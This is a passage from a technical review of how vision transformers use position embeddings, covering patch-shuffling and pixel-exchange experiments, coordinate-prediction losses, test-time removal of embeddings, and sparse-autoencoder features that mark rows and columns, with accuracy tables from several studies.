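Dosovitskiy and colleagues suspected that spatial encoding matters less for a ViT because its input is a 14×14 grid of patches rather than a 224×224 grid of pixels. They offered this to explain why different kinds of embedding, any of which can represent so small a grid, perform alike, so it bears only indirectly on why a network with no embedding does well. Chen and colleagues took their own result as evidence that a ViT can learn strong representations from an unordered set of patches, much as older text classifiers worked from an unordered set of words. They also read the small drop in performance without embeddings as a sign that the network with embeddings had not made good use of position.

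Both readings assume that patches carry most of what a classifier needs, even without their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019) had tested this on convolutional networks in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. Their BagNet scores each small square of an image separately for every class and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the squares cannot affect the result. With squares of 17×17 pixels, close to the size of a ViT patch, BagNet did about as well as AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With squares of 33×33 pixels, its five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.6% of images.

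BagNet's accuracy is a lower bound for a ViT without position embeddings, because BagNet processes each patch independently and a ViT can combine information across patches. Self-attention still works without a positional signal, so a patch of brown fur can count as evidence for a dog when another patch shows a dog's nose, wherever the two are in the image. Nguyen and colleagues give this exchange of information as the reason their transformers outperform local networks like BagNet.

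If intact patches explain the small loss, breaking them up should hurt much more than losing their order. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the ViT-Base in the table. They kept the learned position embeddings and swapped pairs of pixels anywhere in the image before cutting it into 256-pixel tokens. They used the same swaps for every training and test image. A 224×224 image can be divided into 25,088 pairs of pixels.

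| Pairs exchanged | Share of all pairs | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.8 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 82.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 81.9 |
| 10,000 | 39.9% | 80.5 |
| 20,000 | 79.7% | 77.5 |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 57.6 |

Exchanging nearly all the pixels lowers accuracy by 25.2 points, while removing the embeddings lowers it by 1.6. The loss is far from proportional to the number of exchanges, since the network still reaches 77.5% after 20,000. If no pixel moves twice, as the shares imply, about a fifth of the pixels are then still in place, or 52 per patch, which is enough for a coarse picture of an edge or a texture. After 25,000 exchanges, fewer than one pixel per patch remains where it was. Accuracy falls steeply between these two points, as the last local shape disappears. Exchanging distant pixels also lowered accuracy more than exchanging nearby ones.

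Nguyen and colleagues conclude that cutting the image into patches matters much more to a ViT than its position embeddings do. The comparison needs some care, because the two treatments damage the image in different ways. Write $S_i$ for the list of 256 pixels that make up token $i$. The token enters the network as

$$z_i = W x_{S_i} + p_i ,$$

with the same matrix $W$ for all tokens. A fixed exchange of pixels changes only the lists $S_i$ and destroys no information. A network could in principle learn which pixel went where. Removing the embeddings does destroy information, because many different pictures then become the same bag of patches. So the treatment that preserves all the information costs sixteen times as much accuracy.

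The reason is that all patches share the matrix $W$. In an ordinary image, the lists $S_i$ all have the same shape, a square moved across the picture, so a row of $W$ that detects a vertical edge in one patch detects it in all 196. After the exchange, each list is a different scatter of pixels, and no single row of $W$ can detect an edge in all of them. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They also trained transformers that treat each pixel as a token, with learned embeddings, and these did slightly better than networks with 2×2-pixel patches (86.4% against 83.7% on CIFAR-100 for the small size). So a transformer does not need ready-made patches, as long as it receives position information and can apply the same weights everywhere.

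The shared matrix also explains why Jelassi and colleagues' ViT lost no accuracy when they rearranged whole squares of the image, which left every patch intact.

### Working out position from content

A network without position embeddings may also infer where patches belong from what they show. For example, a roof edge that leaves one patch at the right has to continue in another, and sky usually lies above grass. This is consistent with the permutation argument, which only rules out using a patch's place in the input sequence.

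Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues (2022) turned this inference into a training method in *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy*. Their method, MP3, gives a transformer the patches of an image without any positional signal and trains it to classify each patch by its position in the grid. To make the task harder, MP3 hides a random subset of the patches from attention, so the network has to predict each position from an incomplete image. Networks pretrained this way and then trained to classify images could outperform networks trained from scratch with full position information, even when the pretrained networks had no position embeddings.

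A model can therefore recover much of the layout from patch content alone, at least when it is trained to do so. This does not show that an ordinary classifier without position embeddings does the same. It is trained only to predict the right class, and it might do that by detecting eyes, fur and grass without working out how they are arranged.

Liu and colleagues make the position task part of classifier training. Their ViT has no positional signal. During training, two small networks read each final patch vector and estimate its row $r_i$ and column $c_i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss on an image with a 14×14 grid is

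$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{196}\sum_{i}\tfrac12\Big[\ell\big(\hat r_i,\tfrac{r_i}{13}\big)+\ell\big(\hat c_i,\tfrac{c_i}{13}\big)\Big],$$

where rows and columns count from 0 and $\ell$ is half the squared error for the small errors that matter here. After training, they discard the two small networks. What remains is a plain ViT without embeddings.

The weight $\lambda$ is large, 100 for ViT-Small and 300 for ViT-Base, because the coordinate errors are numerically small. A network that places every patch in the middle of the image has a coordinate loss of about 0.048. Multiplied by 300, this is 14.4, about three times the classification loss of a network that guesses among 100 classes (4.6). If every patch is misplaced by only one row and one column, the weighted loss is still 0.9, so training continues to penalize position errors after the large ones are gone.

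| ImageNet-100 accuracy (%) | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No positional signal | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| Learned embeddings | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Rotary encoding | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| No positional signal, with coordinate loss | 69.8 | 72.3 |

These are averages over four training runs. On ViT-Base, the coordinate loss also beat two methods that adjust attention scores according to the distance or offset between patches (65.9% and 67.8%). Liu and colleagues report gains in segmentation and depth estimation too.

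By the permutation argument, the ViT-Base that scores 72.3% gives the same class score to a photograph and to any rearrangement of its patches. It computes any coordinates from the content of the patches, so it would compute the same ones for a scrambled picture. If two patches of cloudless sky have exactly the same pixels, their final vectors are equal and the network must assign both the same coordinates. It still scored higher than the networks that received position directly. For this dataset and this amount of training, then, a network can classify well without a positional signal, but ordinary training with class labels does not produce such a network.

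The cause of the gain is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that training a network to make position recoverable is better than supplying position. But the coordinate loss also gives the network 196 extra training targets per image, and on a dataset of 100 classes almost any sensible extra task might help. They report no run that adds the coordinate loss to a network with position embeddings, and none that adds a task unrelated to position, such as predicting each patch's average colour. They also set $\lambda$ for each model size but left the competing methods at their default settings. They trained the networks from scratch on moderate image sizes, and results after large-scale pretraining could differ.

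Tests at other image sizes suggest that the learned coordinates are partly specific to the training grid. When Liu and colleagues trained only on 224×224 images, accuracy on 160×160 images fell by 12.2 points with the coordinate loss and by 8.0 with rotary encoding, leaving both at about 60%. When they mixed three image sizes during training, the coordinate-loss network led at both 160×160 (68.0% against 62.0% for rotary encoding) and 416×416 (77.4% against 70.8%).

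### Position from other parts of the network

A network without position embeddings can still get position information from another component. The permutation argument fails if any operation treats a patch differently depending on its neighbours in the grid, and convolutions are the most common such operation.

Zhang and colleagues added a small convolution beside every transformer block. It puts the patch vectors back into their 14×14 grid and, for each channel separately, takes a weighted sum over a 3×3 neighbourhood. The result goes into the block's output. In ViT-Tiny this adds about 23,000 parameters to 5.5 million. With the convolutions in place, embeddings hardly mattered:

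| ViT-Small accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with embeddings | 95.1 | 74.0 | 60.9 |
| Plain, without embeddings | 89.3 | 65.7 | 54.0 |
| Convolutions, with embeddings | 97.0 | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| Convolutions, without embeddings | 97.0 | 80.1 | 66.6 |

The first two rows show a loss of 6 to 8 points, so the last two rows alone are not enough to conclude that these datasets need no positional signal. In ViT-Tiny, adding a shortcut around each block without the convolution left accuracy well below the plain network's.

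A 3×3 convolution supplies relative position because it has a separate weight for each of the nine positions in its window. It can also supply absolute position, because the grid is usually padded with zeros so that the window fits at the border. Suppose all patches hold the value 1 and all nine weights are 1/9. A patch in the interior then gets 1, a patch on an edge gets 6/9 because three of its neighbours are zeros, and a corner patch gets 4/9. Each further convolution carries the difference one patch inwards, so on a 14×14 grid it reaches the middle after seven layers. Chu and colleagues used this effect deliberately in their conditional encoding, which generates the positional signal with a padded convolution over neighbouring patches.

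Other designs do this less visibly. SegFormer, a segmentation network, has no position embeddings, but Liu and colleagues point out that it has overlapping patches and convolutions inside its MLPs. Overlapping patches share pixels, so the network can identify two patches as neighbours by the strip they have in common.

Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*, supply position through the attention scores. They draw eight paths through the grid, each visiting every patch once. For each path, they compute a factor $\gamma^{n}$ that shrinks with the number of steps $n$ between two patches. The network learns $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 0.9 for neighbours on the path and 0.23 for patches 14 steps apart. The network multiplies the attention score of the two patches by the average of the eight factors.

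On ImageNet, DeiT-Base with this mask scored 81.9% with position embeddings and 81.5% without. The ordinary DeiT-Base, with embeddings and no mask, scored 81.8%. The 0.4-point loss appears to be the smallest of all, but it measures only what embeddings add when the mask already encodes which patches are near each other. Candogan and colleagues do not report a score for DeiT-Base with neither the mask nor embeddings, so their results do not show how much of the usual loss the mask prevents. When they replaced the orderly paths with random ones in DeiT-Small, training failed to reach a meaningful accuracy.

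One way to check for hidden sources of position is to shuffle the patches after the image is divided, without giving the network any information about the new order, and compare the class scores before and after. If the network has no positional signal, the scores agree up to rounding error.

### Compressed and blurred images

If local texture is enough to recognise most clean photographs, accuracy on them may hide what the positional signal contributes. Mannes tested this by degrading the texture. The study trained five kinds of small ViT from scratch on ImageNet-100, with four runs of each. Three used learned, sinusoidal or rotary position encoding, and a fourth used none. The fifth had position embeddings, but the patches were constantly reshuffled, which made the embeddings uninformative.

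At test time, Mannes saved the images as JPEG files at quality 5, close to the lowest setting, or blurred them with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. JPEG compresses blocks of 8×8 pixels separately. At this quality little more than the average colour of a block survives, so a 16×16 patch becomes roughly four flat squares. The coarse layout of the picture remains. The "fragility" of a network is the share of its accuracy that it loses,

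$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy on degraded images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}} .$$

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Share lost to JPEG | Share lost to blur | Accuracy left after JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 69.0 | 30% | 15% | 48 |
| Sinusoidal embeddings | 65.7 | 44% | 21% | 37 |
| Learned embeddings | 64.1 | 43% | 18% | 36 |
| Patches reshuffled in training | 56.0 | 63% | 24% | 21 |
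| No positional signal | 56.8 | 65% | 30% | 20 |

(The last column is calculated from the others. The study's text gives a JPEG loss of about 66% for both networks without stable positions, slightly more than its results table shows.) Learned embeddings add 7 points on clean images and 16 after compression, when rotary encoding adds 28.

The reshuffled networks have the same embeddings and the same number of parameters as the networks with learned embeddings, yet they do no better on clean images than networks without embeddings. The benefit of learned embeddings therefore comes from the information in them, not from the extra parameters. Under blur, the reshuffled networks lose somewhat less accuracy than those without embeddings, which Mannes takes as a hint that even uninformative embeddings can help indirectly.

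Mannes connects these results to the spatial structure of the hidden states, which depends on content alone in the last two kinds of network. In the other three, Mannes argues, this structure stays stable when the content of the patches becomes unreliable. That would explain the order in the table, but a simpler explanation is that weaker classifiers may be more fragile, whatever the reason for their weakness. The networks that do better on clean images almost always lose less accuracy to compression. Mannes answers that the networks differ much more in fragility than in clean accuracy. A stronger test would compare networks with equal clean accuracy, for example by stopping the training of one with position embeddings early.

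In a further experiment, Mannes scaled the learned position embeddings in trained networks by a factor $\alpha$ and measured the share of accuracy lost to JPEG compression. With the patches shuffled, Mannes also measured how much SSDC, the correlation between similarity and nearness, rose across the first block.

| $\alpha$ | Rise in SSDC | Share lost to JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 48% |
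| 0.6 | 0.10 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 65% |

As the embeddings shrink, the spatial structure disappears and the network becomes more fragile. After the structure is gone, fragility increases only slightly, ending near the 65% measured in networks trained without embeddings. In a single run with sinusoidal embeddings, the structure and the fragility both changed more gradually.

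This pattern is consistent with spatial structure protecting the network, but it is weak evidence for a causal link. Both quantities depend on $\alpha$ and would change together even if neither affected the other. Shrinking the embeddings also gives the network inputs unlike any it had in training, which can itself harm performance. Mannes acknowledges that the test does not separate the effect of losing spatial structure from that of the weaker signal, and calls the relationship strong without claiming to have isolated the cause. It is an open question whether the relationship holds for larger or pretrained networks, or for changes other than compression and blur.

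### What the loss of accuracy measures

ViT-Base loses only 1.6 points on ImageNet when trained without position embeddings, which shows that training can largely make up for the missing positional signal. A network trained with position embeddings did not need to learn substitutes for them, and may still depend on them for most of its decisions.

The average also doesn't show how many images the two networks differ on. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so 1.6 points is a net difference of 800. One network could be right on 4,800 images that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 4,000 that the other gets right, and the gap would still be 1.6 points.

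Even a large drop in accuracy when training without position embeddings is not strict proof that a network trained with them relies on them. The embeddings might help early in training and become irrelevant later. The finished network would then need no positional signal, and training without the signal would have failed to find that solution. The coordinate-loss experiment makes this more plausible, since there too a good solution existed that ordinary training missed. A test-time ablation can settle whether this happened.

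## Shuffling patches and removing embeddings after training

The first studies to disrupt position at test time, in 2021, rearranged pieces of the image. Accuracy stayed high enough that some researchers concluded the networks depend little on their position embeddings. In 2026, Mannes and colleagues removed or permuted the positional signal itself, and accuracy fell by 41 to 61 points. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the size of the pieces and from what each study compared its scores with.

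### One experiment under two names

By the permutation argument, shuffling whole patches has the same effect on the class score as rearranging their position embeddings, since both produce the same pairs of patch and embedding. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, note this equivalence and shuffle the patches, while Mannes and colleagues permute the embeddings. In models with rotary encoding, the rotation angles take the place of the embeddings.

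The equivalence holds only if the cuts fall on patch borders. A piece that ends in the middle of a patch leaves a seam inside the patch, which exchanging embeddings cannot reproduce.

### How much a shuffle destroys

Shuffling experiments usually cut the image into square tiles, each of which may contain many patches. A 14×14 grid has 2×14×13 = 364 pairs of patches that lie side by side or one above the other. Shuffling four tiles of 7×7 patches keeps together the 84 such pairs inside each tile, or 336 of the 364. Shuffling 49 tiles of 2×2 patches keeps 196 together.

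If every patch moves separately, neighbours stay adjacent only by chance. The grid has 19,110 possible pairs of positions, of which 364 are adjacent, so two former neighbours have a 1.9% chance of being adjacent after the shuffle. On average, about seven pairs of neighbours remain adjacent, and fewer than two of those keep their original orientation.

| Tiles | Patches per tile | Neighbouring pairs kept | Patches still in their own place |
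|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 49 | 336 (92%) | 25% |
| 7×7 | 4 | 196 (54%) | 2% |
| 14×14 | 1 | about 7 (2%) | 0.5% |

(The first two rows leave out neighbours that meet by chance. The last column is an average over random shuffles.)

Shuffling four tiles moves most patches to a new place but leaves most of them with the same neighbours. A dog's whole face may fit into one tile of 112×112 pixels, so a network that still recognises the dog could be relying heavily on position to relate the eyes to the muzzle. A report that a network tolerates shuffling is therefore hard to interpret without the tile size.

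A shuffle with more tiles isn't necessarily harder for the model. Dividing a 224-pixel image into an 8×8 grid gives tiles 28 pixels wide, while the patches are 16 pixels wide. After the shuffle, only 64 of the 196 patches contain pixels from a single tile. A 14×14 shuffle breaks up more of the picture but leaves every patch whole.

### Shuffling experiments since 2021

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) reported in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that with half the patches blacked out, the small ViT DeiT-S still classified 70% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size. To test whether position embeddings helped the ViT fill the gaps, they shuffled image tiles. The DeiT networks kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional ones, and Naseer and colleagues concluded that positional encoding is "not absolutely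 crucial" for correct classification.

Their other results complicate this conclusion. Accuracy peaked at 196 tiles, where the cuts match the network's own patches, so part of the loss at other tile counts came from damaged patches. A ViT trained without position embeddings also withstood shuffling better than one trained with them. The permutation argument predicts this for whole patches, since shuffling them can't change the class score of a network without a positional signal. The other network's greater sensitivity therefore suggests that it relies on its embeddings.

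Tolerance to shuffling also depended on texture and patch size. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiTs on Stylized ImageNet, which removes the natural local texture from images. Shuffling hurt these networks about as much as it hurt a ResNet trained on the same images. A DeiT with smaller patches was more sensitive to shuffling, as one would expect if each patch shows less of an object.

Qin and colleagues tested ViT-Base on 384×384 images, which give a 24×24 grid of patches. Shuffling tiles of 32×32 pixels, or 2×2 patches, lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 57.8%. These tiles keep about half of neighbouring patch pairs together (576 of 1,104). With 24-pixel tiles, accuracy fell to 32.9%, while a similar convolutional network scored 9.2%. These tiles are one and a half patches wide, so more than half of the patches (320 of 576) contain a seam where tiles meet. They are also smaller than the 32-pixel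 tiles, so the further loss can't all be attributed to seams.

The convolutional comparison is a poor guide to whether a ViT uses its position embeddings. *Knowledge distillation to effectively attain both region-of-interest and global semantics* (2024) gives accuracies for five networks on food photographs before and after a random permutation of the input:

| Network | Intact (%) | Permuted (%) | Share of accuracy kept |
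|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 51.8 | 26.1 | 50% |
| DeiT-Base | 55.9 | 29.3 | 52% |
| DeiT-Base, trained with a convolutional teacher | 59.2 | 27.0 | 46% |
| Mixer-Base | 54.4 | 27.8 | 51% |
| MobileNetV2 (convolutional) | 54.8 | 13.7 | 25% |

The study attributes the transformers' scores to permutation invariance, but Mixer does just as well without attention or permutation invariance. *MLP-Mixer* (2021), which introduced the architecture, shows that its layers for combining patches have a separate weight for each of the 196 positions. Like ViTs, Mixer turns whole patches into tokens using the same weights at every position, and this may matter more here than attention does.

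Training can also close the gap. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, repeated Naseer and colleagues' experiment with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. They trained a second ConvNeXt on images in which patches from another picture replaced some of the originals, with the label mixed in proportion. On shuffled images, its advantage over the ordinary ConvNeXt grew with the number of tiles, and the larger of their two versions was nearly as accurate as an ordinary Swin of the same size class. ConvNeXt has no position embeddings, so its tolerance of shuffling is not evidence about them.

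Qin and colleagues trained a ViT with a penalty for confident or unchanged predictions on transformed images. Accuracy on such images fell almost to the level of guessing. On ordinary images, ViT-Base scored 84.5% when the penalty was applied to images with shuffled patches and 84.4% without the penalty. The network may have learned to detect the seams between patches and avoid confident predictions when it finds them, so the low score on shuffled images does not show that it recognises ordinary images by the arrangement of their patches.

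### Removing or permuting the whole signal

Tests that alter the positional signal avoid the problem of tile size because they leave the patches whole and disturb the entire arrangement. Mannes and colleagues set added embeddings to zero or swapped them between positions. In the rotary networks, they either replaced every rotation with the identity, so that all patches behave as if they were in the same position, or used the rotations of randomly permuted positions.

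| Network | Signal | Intact (%) | Removed (%) | Permuted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-Base | added | 81.2 | 24.9 | 28.5 |
| AugReg ViT-Base | added | 78.6 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| SAM ViT-Base | added | 81.0 | 40.0 | 23.1 |
| DeiT-III ViT-Base | added | 84.6 | 23.5 | 32.1 |
| Rotary ViT-Base | rotary | 84.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 |
| Rotary ViT-Base with a register | rotary | 83.9 | 29.5 | 22.7 |
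| Rotary ViT-Small | rotary | 81.3 | 24.0 | 20.8 |

The scores are top-1 accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images, or 1,000 for AugReg and SAM, where the standard error is about 1.3 points. For the rotary networks, the permuted scores are averages over two permutations. All seven networks rely on their positional signal, whichever kind they have.

Permuting the position embeddings is equivalent to a full 14×14 patch shuffle, so these results can be compared with those of Qin and colleagues. Their ViT-Base and the supervised network here were both pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Theirs scored 57.8% with about half the neighbouring pairs of patches intact, and the one here scored 28.5% with almost none intact. Image size and other details differ, but a lower score with fewer intact pairs is what one would expect from networks that use the arrangement of patches.

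A score of 28.5% is 285 times the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but it also means the network has lost 65% of its accuracy. Qin and colleagues compare their shuffled scores with guessing and stress how much the ViT still gets right, while Mannes and colleagues compare theirs with the intact network. The comparison with guessing shows that individual patches contain enough evidence about the class to identify some images even under misleading positions. Only the comparison with the intact network is evidence of how much the network relies on position. Patches can also support much higher accuracy than 28.5% without their arrangement, since Nguyen and colleagues' ViT-Base reached 81.2% after training without position embeddings.

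Keeping patch positions decodable did little to preserve accuracy. With the supervised network's embeddings set to zero, a probe at block 2 found the exact position of 0.6% of patches, about the level of chance. With the embeddings permuted, it found the position of every patch, yet top-1 accuracy was only 3.6 points higher than with zeroed embeddings. Permutation lowered DeiT-III's accuracy by 52 points, even though the positions of 99.7% of its patches remained decodable. A new probe can learn the permuted arrangement, but the network's weights are still fitted to the original one.

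SAM did worse with permuted embeddings than with none (23.1% against 40.0%), and the same was true of all three rotary networks. Wrong position information can evidently do more harm than none. In the other three networks with added embeddings, removal did more harm. One possible reason is that setting embeddings to zero also deletes the average embedding $\bar p$, which contains no information about position but was present throughout training, while permutation preserves it. Replacing each embedding with $\bar p$ would remove only position, but Mannes and colleagues tested only zeroing and permutation.

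### When the network has a second signal

The effect of removing embeddings depends on what else supplies position. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, masked the embeddings of two small networks at test time. DeiT-Tiny fell from 72.2% to 38.3%, while ConViT-Tiny fell only from 73.1% to 67.1%. ConViT keeps the usual embeddings but also has a positional signal in the attention layers of its first ten blocks. There, each head mixes two sets of attention weights,

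$$a_{ij}=(1-g)\,a^{\text{content}}_{ij}+g\,a^{\text{position}}_{ij},$$

where the second set depends only on the offset between patches and the head learns the share $g$.

d'Ascoli and colleagues take the result to mean that the absolute position in the embeddings is "not very useful". This is fair for ConViT, whose attention layers already supply offsets, but DeiT-Tiny lost almost half of its accuracy. The embeddings were redundant in one network and important in the other.

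They also set $g$ to 0 or 1 by hand after training, which leaves attention based on content alone or on position alone:

| Attention layers changed | Content only (%) | Position only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 62.3 |
| 5 | 53.1 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 1.3 |

Both kinds of attention matter about equally in the early layers, but across all ten layers, losing content attention is far worse than losing positional attention. The ConViT that scored 46.8% still had its added position embeddings, so that score doesn't show how the model performs without any position information.

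### Unfamiliar inputs

All these edits give a network inputs unlike its training data, and networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when the information they need is present. In another experiment, Naseer and colleagues shrank each image to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 frame. ResNet50 classified only about 5% of these images correctly, although each showed the complete picture and the network has no position embeddings to disturb. DeiT-S classified 63% correctly.

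Changing the positional signal alone changed the output, so the finding that the model relies on position still holds, but the objection makes the size of the loss harder to interpret. Some of the 53 points that the supervised ViT-Base lost to permutation may be due to missing spatial information, and some to general disruption from an input unlike any photograph.

Mannes and colleagues use permuted rotations to test whether the loss comes from missing position or from unfamiliar rotations. Removing all rotations puts every patch at offset zero from every other, which a rotary network never encountered in training. Permuting them uses only rotations from training, and each patch keeps the usual set of offsets to the others. Permuting lowers performance about as much as removing the rotations (3 to 7 points more), which they take to mean that the loss comes from missing position. The control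 does rule out unfamiliar rotations as the main cause. Permuted embeddings do the same for added position signals, since the network was trained with each vector.

Neither control removes unfamiliar combinations. After a permutation, the two halves of an eye may appear to be ten rows apart, which no ordinary photograph would show. Probably no test of the whole signal can avoid this, because nearly every wrong arrangement of a photograph's patches is one that does not occur in photographs.

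In the black-frame test, the small image covers exactly 8×8 patches, and each corner lines up with the patch grid. Moving the image from one corner to another therefore gives every one of its patches a different embedding but leaves their contents and the offsets between them unchanged. DeiT-S scored between 62.6% and 63.1% in all four corners, and DeiT-Base between 69.2% and 69.4%. The networks evidently tolerate an unusual embedding for a patch as long as the neighbouring patches have matching ones, probably because random cropping in training prepared them for this. The result makes it less likely that permutation hurts merely by putting familiar contents in unfamiliar places, and more likely that it hurts by breaking the relations between patches. This evidence is still indirect, since the corner test and the permutation test used different networks.

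Edits to selected features inside the network allow a better control. When Mannes and colleagues exchanged positional features between images, giving each patch those from the same place in another image, the network lost at most 0.7 points. The act of editing therefore can't explain the larger losses in their experiments, which the next section covers. This control does not apply to deleting or permuting the entire signal. Omitting the embeddings from a random share of images during training would make their absence familiar, but it would also train the network to work without them and so reduce the reliance one wants to measure.

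### Why the loss is smaller after retraining

Let $\theta_+$ be the weights of a network trained with a positional signal and $\theta_-$ those of one trained without it. Write $A(\theta,\text{on})$ and $A(\theta,\text{off})$ for accuracy with the signal present and absent. Then

$$\underbrace{A(\theta_+,\text{on})-A(\theta_+,\text{off})}_{\text{test-time loss}}=\underbrace{A(\theta_+,\text{on})-A(\theta_-,\text{off})}_{\text{retraining loss}}+\underbrace{A(\theta_-,\text{off})-A(\theta_+,\text{off})}_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

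The mismatch is the accuracy a model loses because its weights were trained with position embeddings that are missing at test time. DeiT-Tiny allows a fairly direct estimate, because Chu and colleagues' retraining ablation and d'Ascoli and colleagues' masking experiment start from the same accuracy, 72.2%. Training without embeddings gave 68.2%, and masking them after training gave 38.3%. Of the 33.9 points lost by masking, 4.0 are also lost when the model is trained without embeddings, and the other 29.9 are due to mismatch.

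A hypothetical attention head shows how the mismatch can become so large. Suppose position adds 6 to the scores of a patch's four neighbours and nothing to the other 192, and that content makes no difference. The softmax then gives the neighbours $4e^6/(4e^6+192)$, or 89%, of the attention. Without the positional signal, they get 4/196, or 2%. The head then averages the whole image instead of summarising the patch's surroundings, and later layers receive input they were not trained to process. A network trained without the signal would never have learned this head, but it might have learned one that attends to patches with similar fur.

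Accuracy can also fall much more when content is removed from attention after training than when a model is trained without it. ConViT-Tiny's accuracy fell to 1.3% when d'Ascoli and colleagues removed content from its gated attention layers after training. Jelassi and colleagues' small ViT, whose attention depended on position alone from the start, came within 3.0 points of the ordinary version. The architectures differ, and ConViT's last two layers still had ordinary attention, but the comparison suggests that the first result is weak evidence that an ImageNet classifier needs content-based attention. A large drop in accuracy when position information is removed or scrambled after training is equally weak evidence that a classifier needs position.

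Qin and colleagues' results show a similar contrast for shuffling. A ViT-Base trained on ordinary images lost 26 points of accuracy when they shuffled 32-pixel tiles at test time. One trained only on shuffled images scored 79.1% on ordinary ones, 5 points below the usual network. The two comparisons use different test images, but again, training without the original arrangement lowered accuracy much less than removing it after training.

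The replacement was less reliable on other kinds of images. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, the network trained on shuffled patches was 17 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, a drop of almost half. It had learned to classify photographs from features that survive shuffling, many of which evidently do not carry over to drawings.

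## Editing positional features and rotations inside trained networks

Removing or permuting a whole positional signal disrupts a trained network in many ways at once. An experimenter can instead change only the part of a hidden state that marks a patch's row, and compare the damage with that from a similar edit unrelated to position. Mannes and colleagues did this in an October 2026 preprint for networks with added embeddings and, by a different method, for networks with rotary embeddings. They tested only ViT-Small and ViT-Base on 224×224 ImageNet images, so the results may not carry over to larger networks or other tasks.

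### Features that mark rows and columns

The 768 numbers in a ViT-Base hidden state seldom stand for anything recognisable one by one. To get units they could edit, Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h=\underbrace{b+\sum_{k=1}^{3840}f_k\,d_k}_{\hat h}+e$$

The vector $b$ and the dictionary vectors $d_k$ are the same for every patch and image. The activation $f_k$ measures how strongly feature $k$ is present in a patch, and at most 64 of the 3,840 activations are nonzero. The error $e$ is the remainder after the sum is subtracted, and it accounts for 11–14% of the variance on held-out images. Each of the four networks with added embeddings (supervised, AugReg, SAM and DINO) has its own autoencoder, trained on the states that enter block 2. At that depth the spatial structure is already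 strong, and ten blocks remain for an edit to take effect.

An autoencoder learns only to reconstruct hidden states, so Mannes and colleagues had to look for positional features afterwards. They averaged each feature's activation at every place in the grid, then divided the mean in its most active row by the mean over the whole grid. This row selectivity is 1 for a feature that is equally active everywhere, 7 for one split evenly between two of the 14 rows, and 14 for one confined to a single row. Column selectivity works the same way. For each of the 196 places, they kept the most row-selective and the most column-selective of the features that were especially active there. Many places shared features, so only 18 to 24 features per network remained.

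The supervised network has ten row features and ten column features. Nine of each kind each cover a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands cover the grid in order. Each feature is active in the same band whether the picture shows cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano, and shuffling the patches doesn't move the band. In the other networks, the bands are a little less clear. For one example patch, SAM's row feature has a second band near the bottom of the image, and DINO's column feature is weak and diffuse. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which analysed DINO with a dictionary of 32,000 units, also found that position information compresses into two dimensions.

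### Removing one axis

To test whether the network stores rows and columns separately, Mannes and colleagues set the features for one axis to zero and fitted regressions for both coordinates. The table gives the $R^2$ for the axis whose features they set to zero.

| Network | Row, before | Row, after | Column, before | Column, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
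| DINO | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| AugReg | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| SAM | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.27 |

("Before" means after reconstruction by the autoencoder, with no feature removed.)

On a 14-row grid, an $R^2$ of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 0.4 rows, and 0.52 to 2.8 rows. For the other axis, $R^2$ fell by at most 0.055 and stayed above 0.92. This small drop is more informative than the loss on the edited axis, some of which was expected because the features had been selected for varying along that axis.

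Removing features lowered the exact-position probe's accuracy sooner than it lowered SSDC, the correlation between patches' similarity and nearness. In the supervised network, zeroing four features lowered the probe's accuracy from 99.7% to 95.9%, zeroing eight lowered it to 60.5%, and zeroing all 20 lowered it to 22.9%. SSDC fell mostly when the last few features were zeroed. The probe becomes less precise as soon as a few bands are missing, while SSDC stays high as long as nearby patches are more alike than distant ones, which a few remaining bands can ensure. After all the features were zeroed, neither measure recovered in later blocks.

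### Exchanging features between places

None of this shows that the classifier uses the features. Testing that requires an edit that changes nothing else, and the autoencoder's error is an obstacle. Replacing $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat h$ lowers the supervised network's top-1 accuracy from 81.2% to 79.3% before any feature changes. Mannes and colleagues therefore added the error back. If $S$ is the set of positional features and $f'_k$ are their new activations, the edited state is

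$$h'=\hat h'+e=h+\sum_{k\in S}(f'_k-f_k)\,d_k .$$

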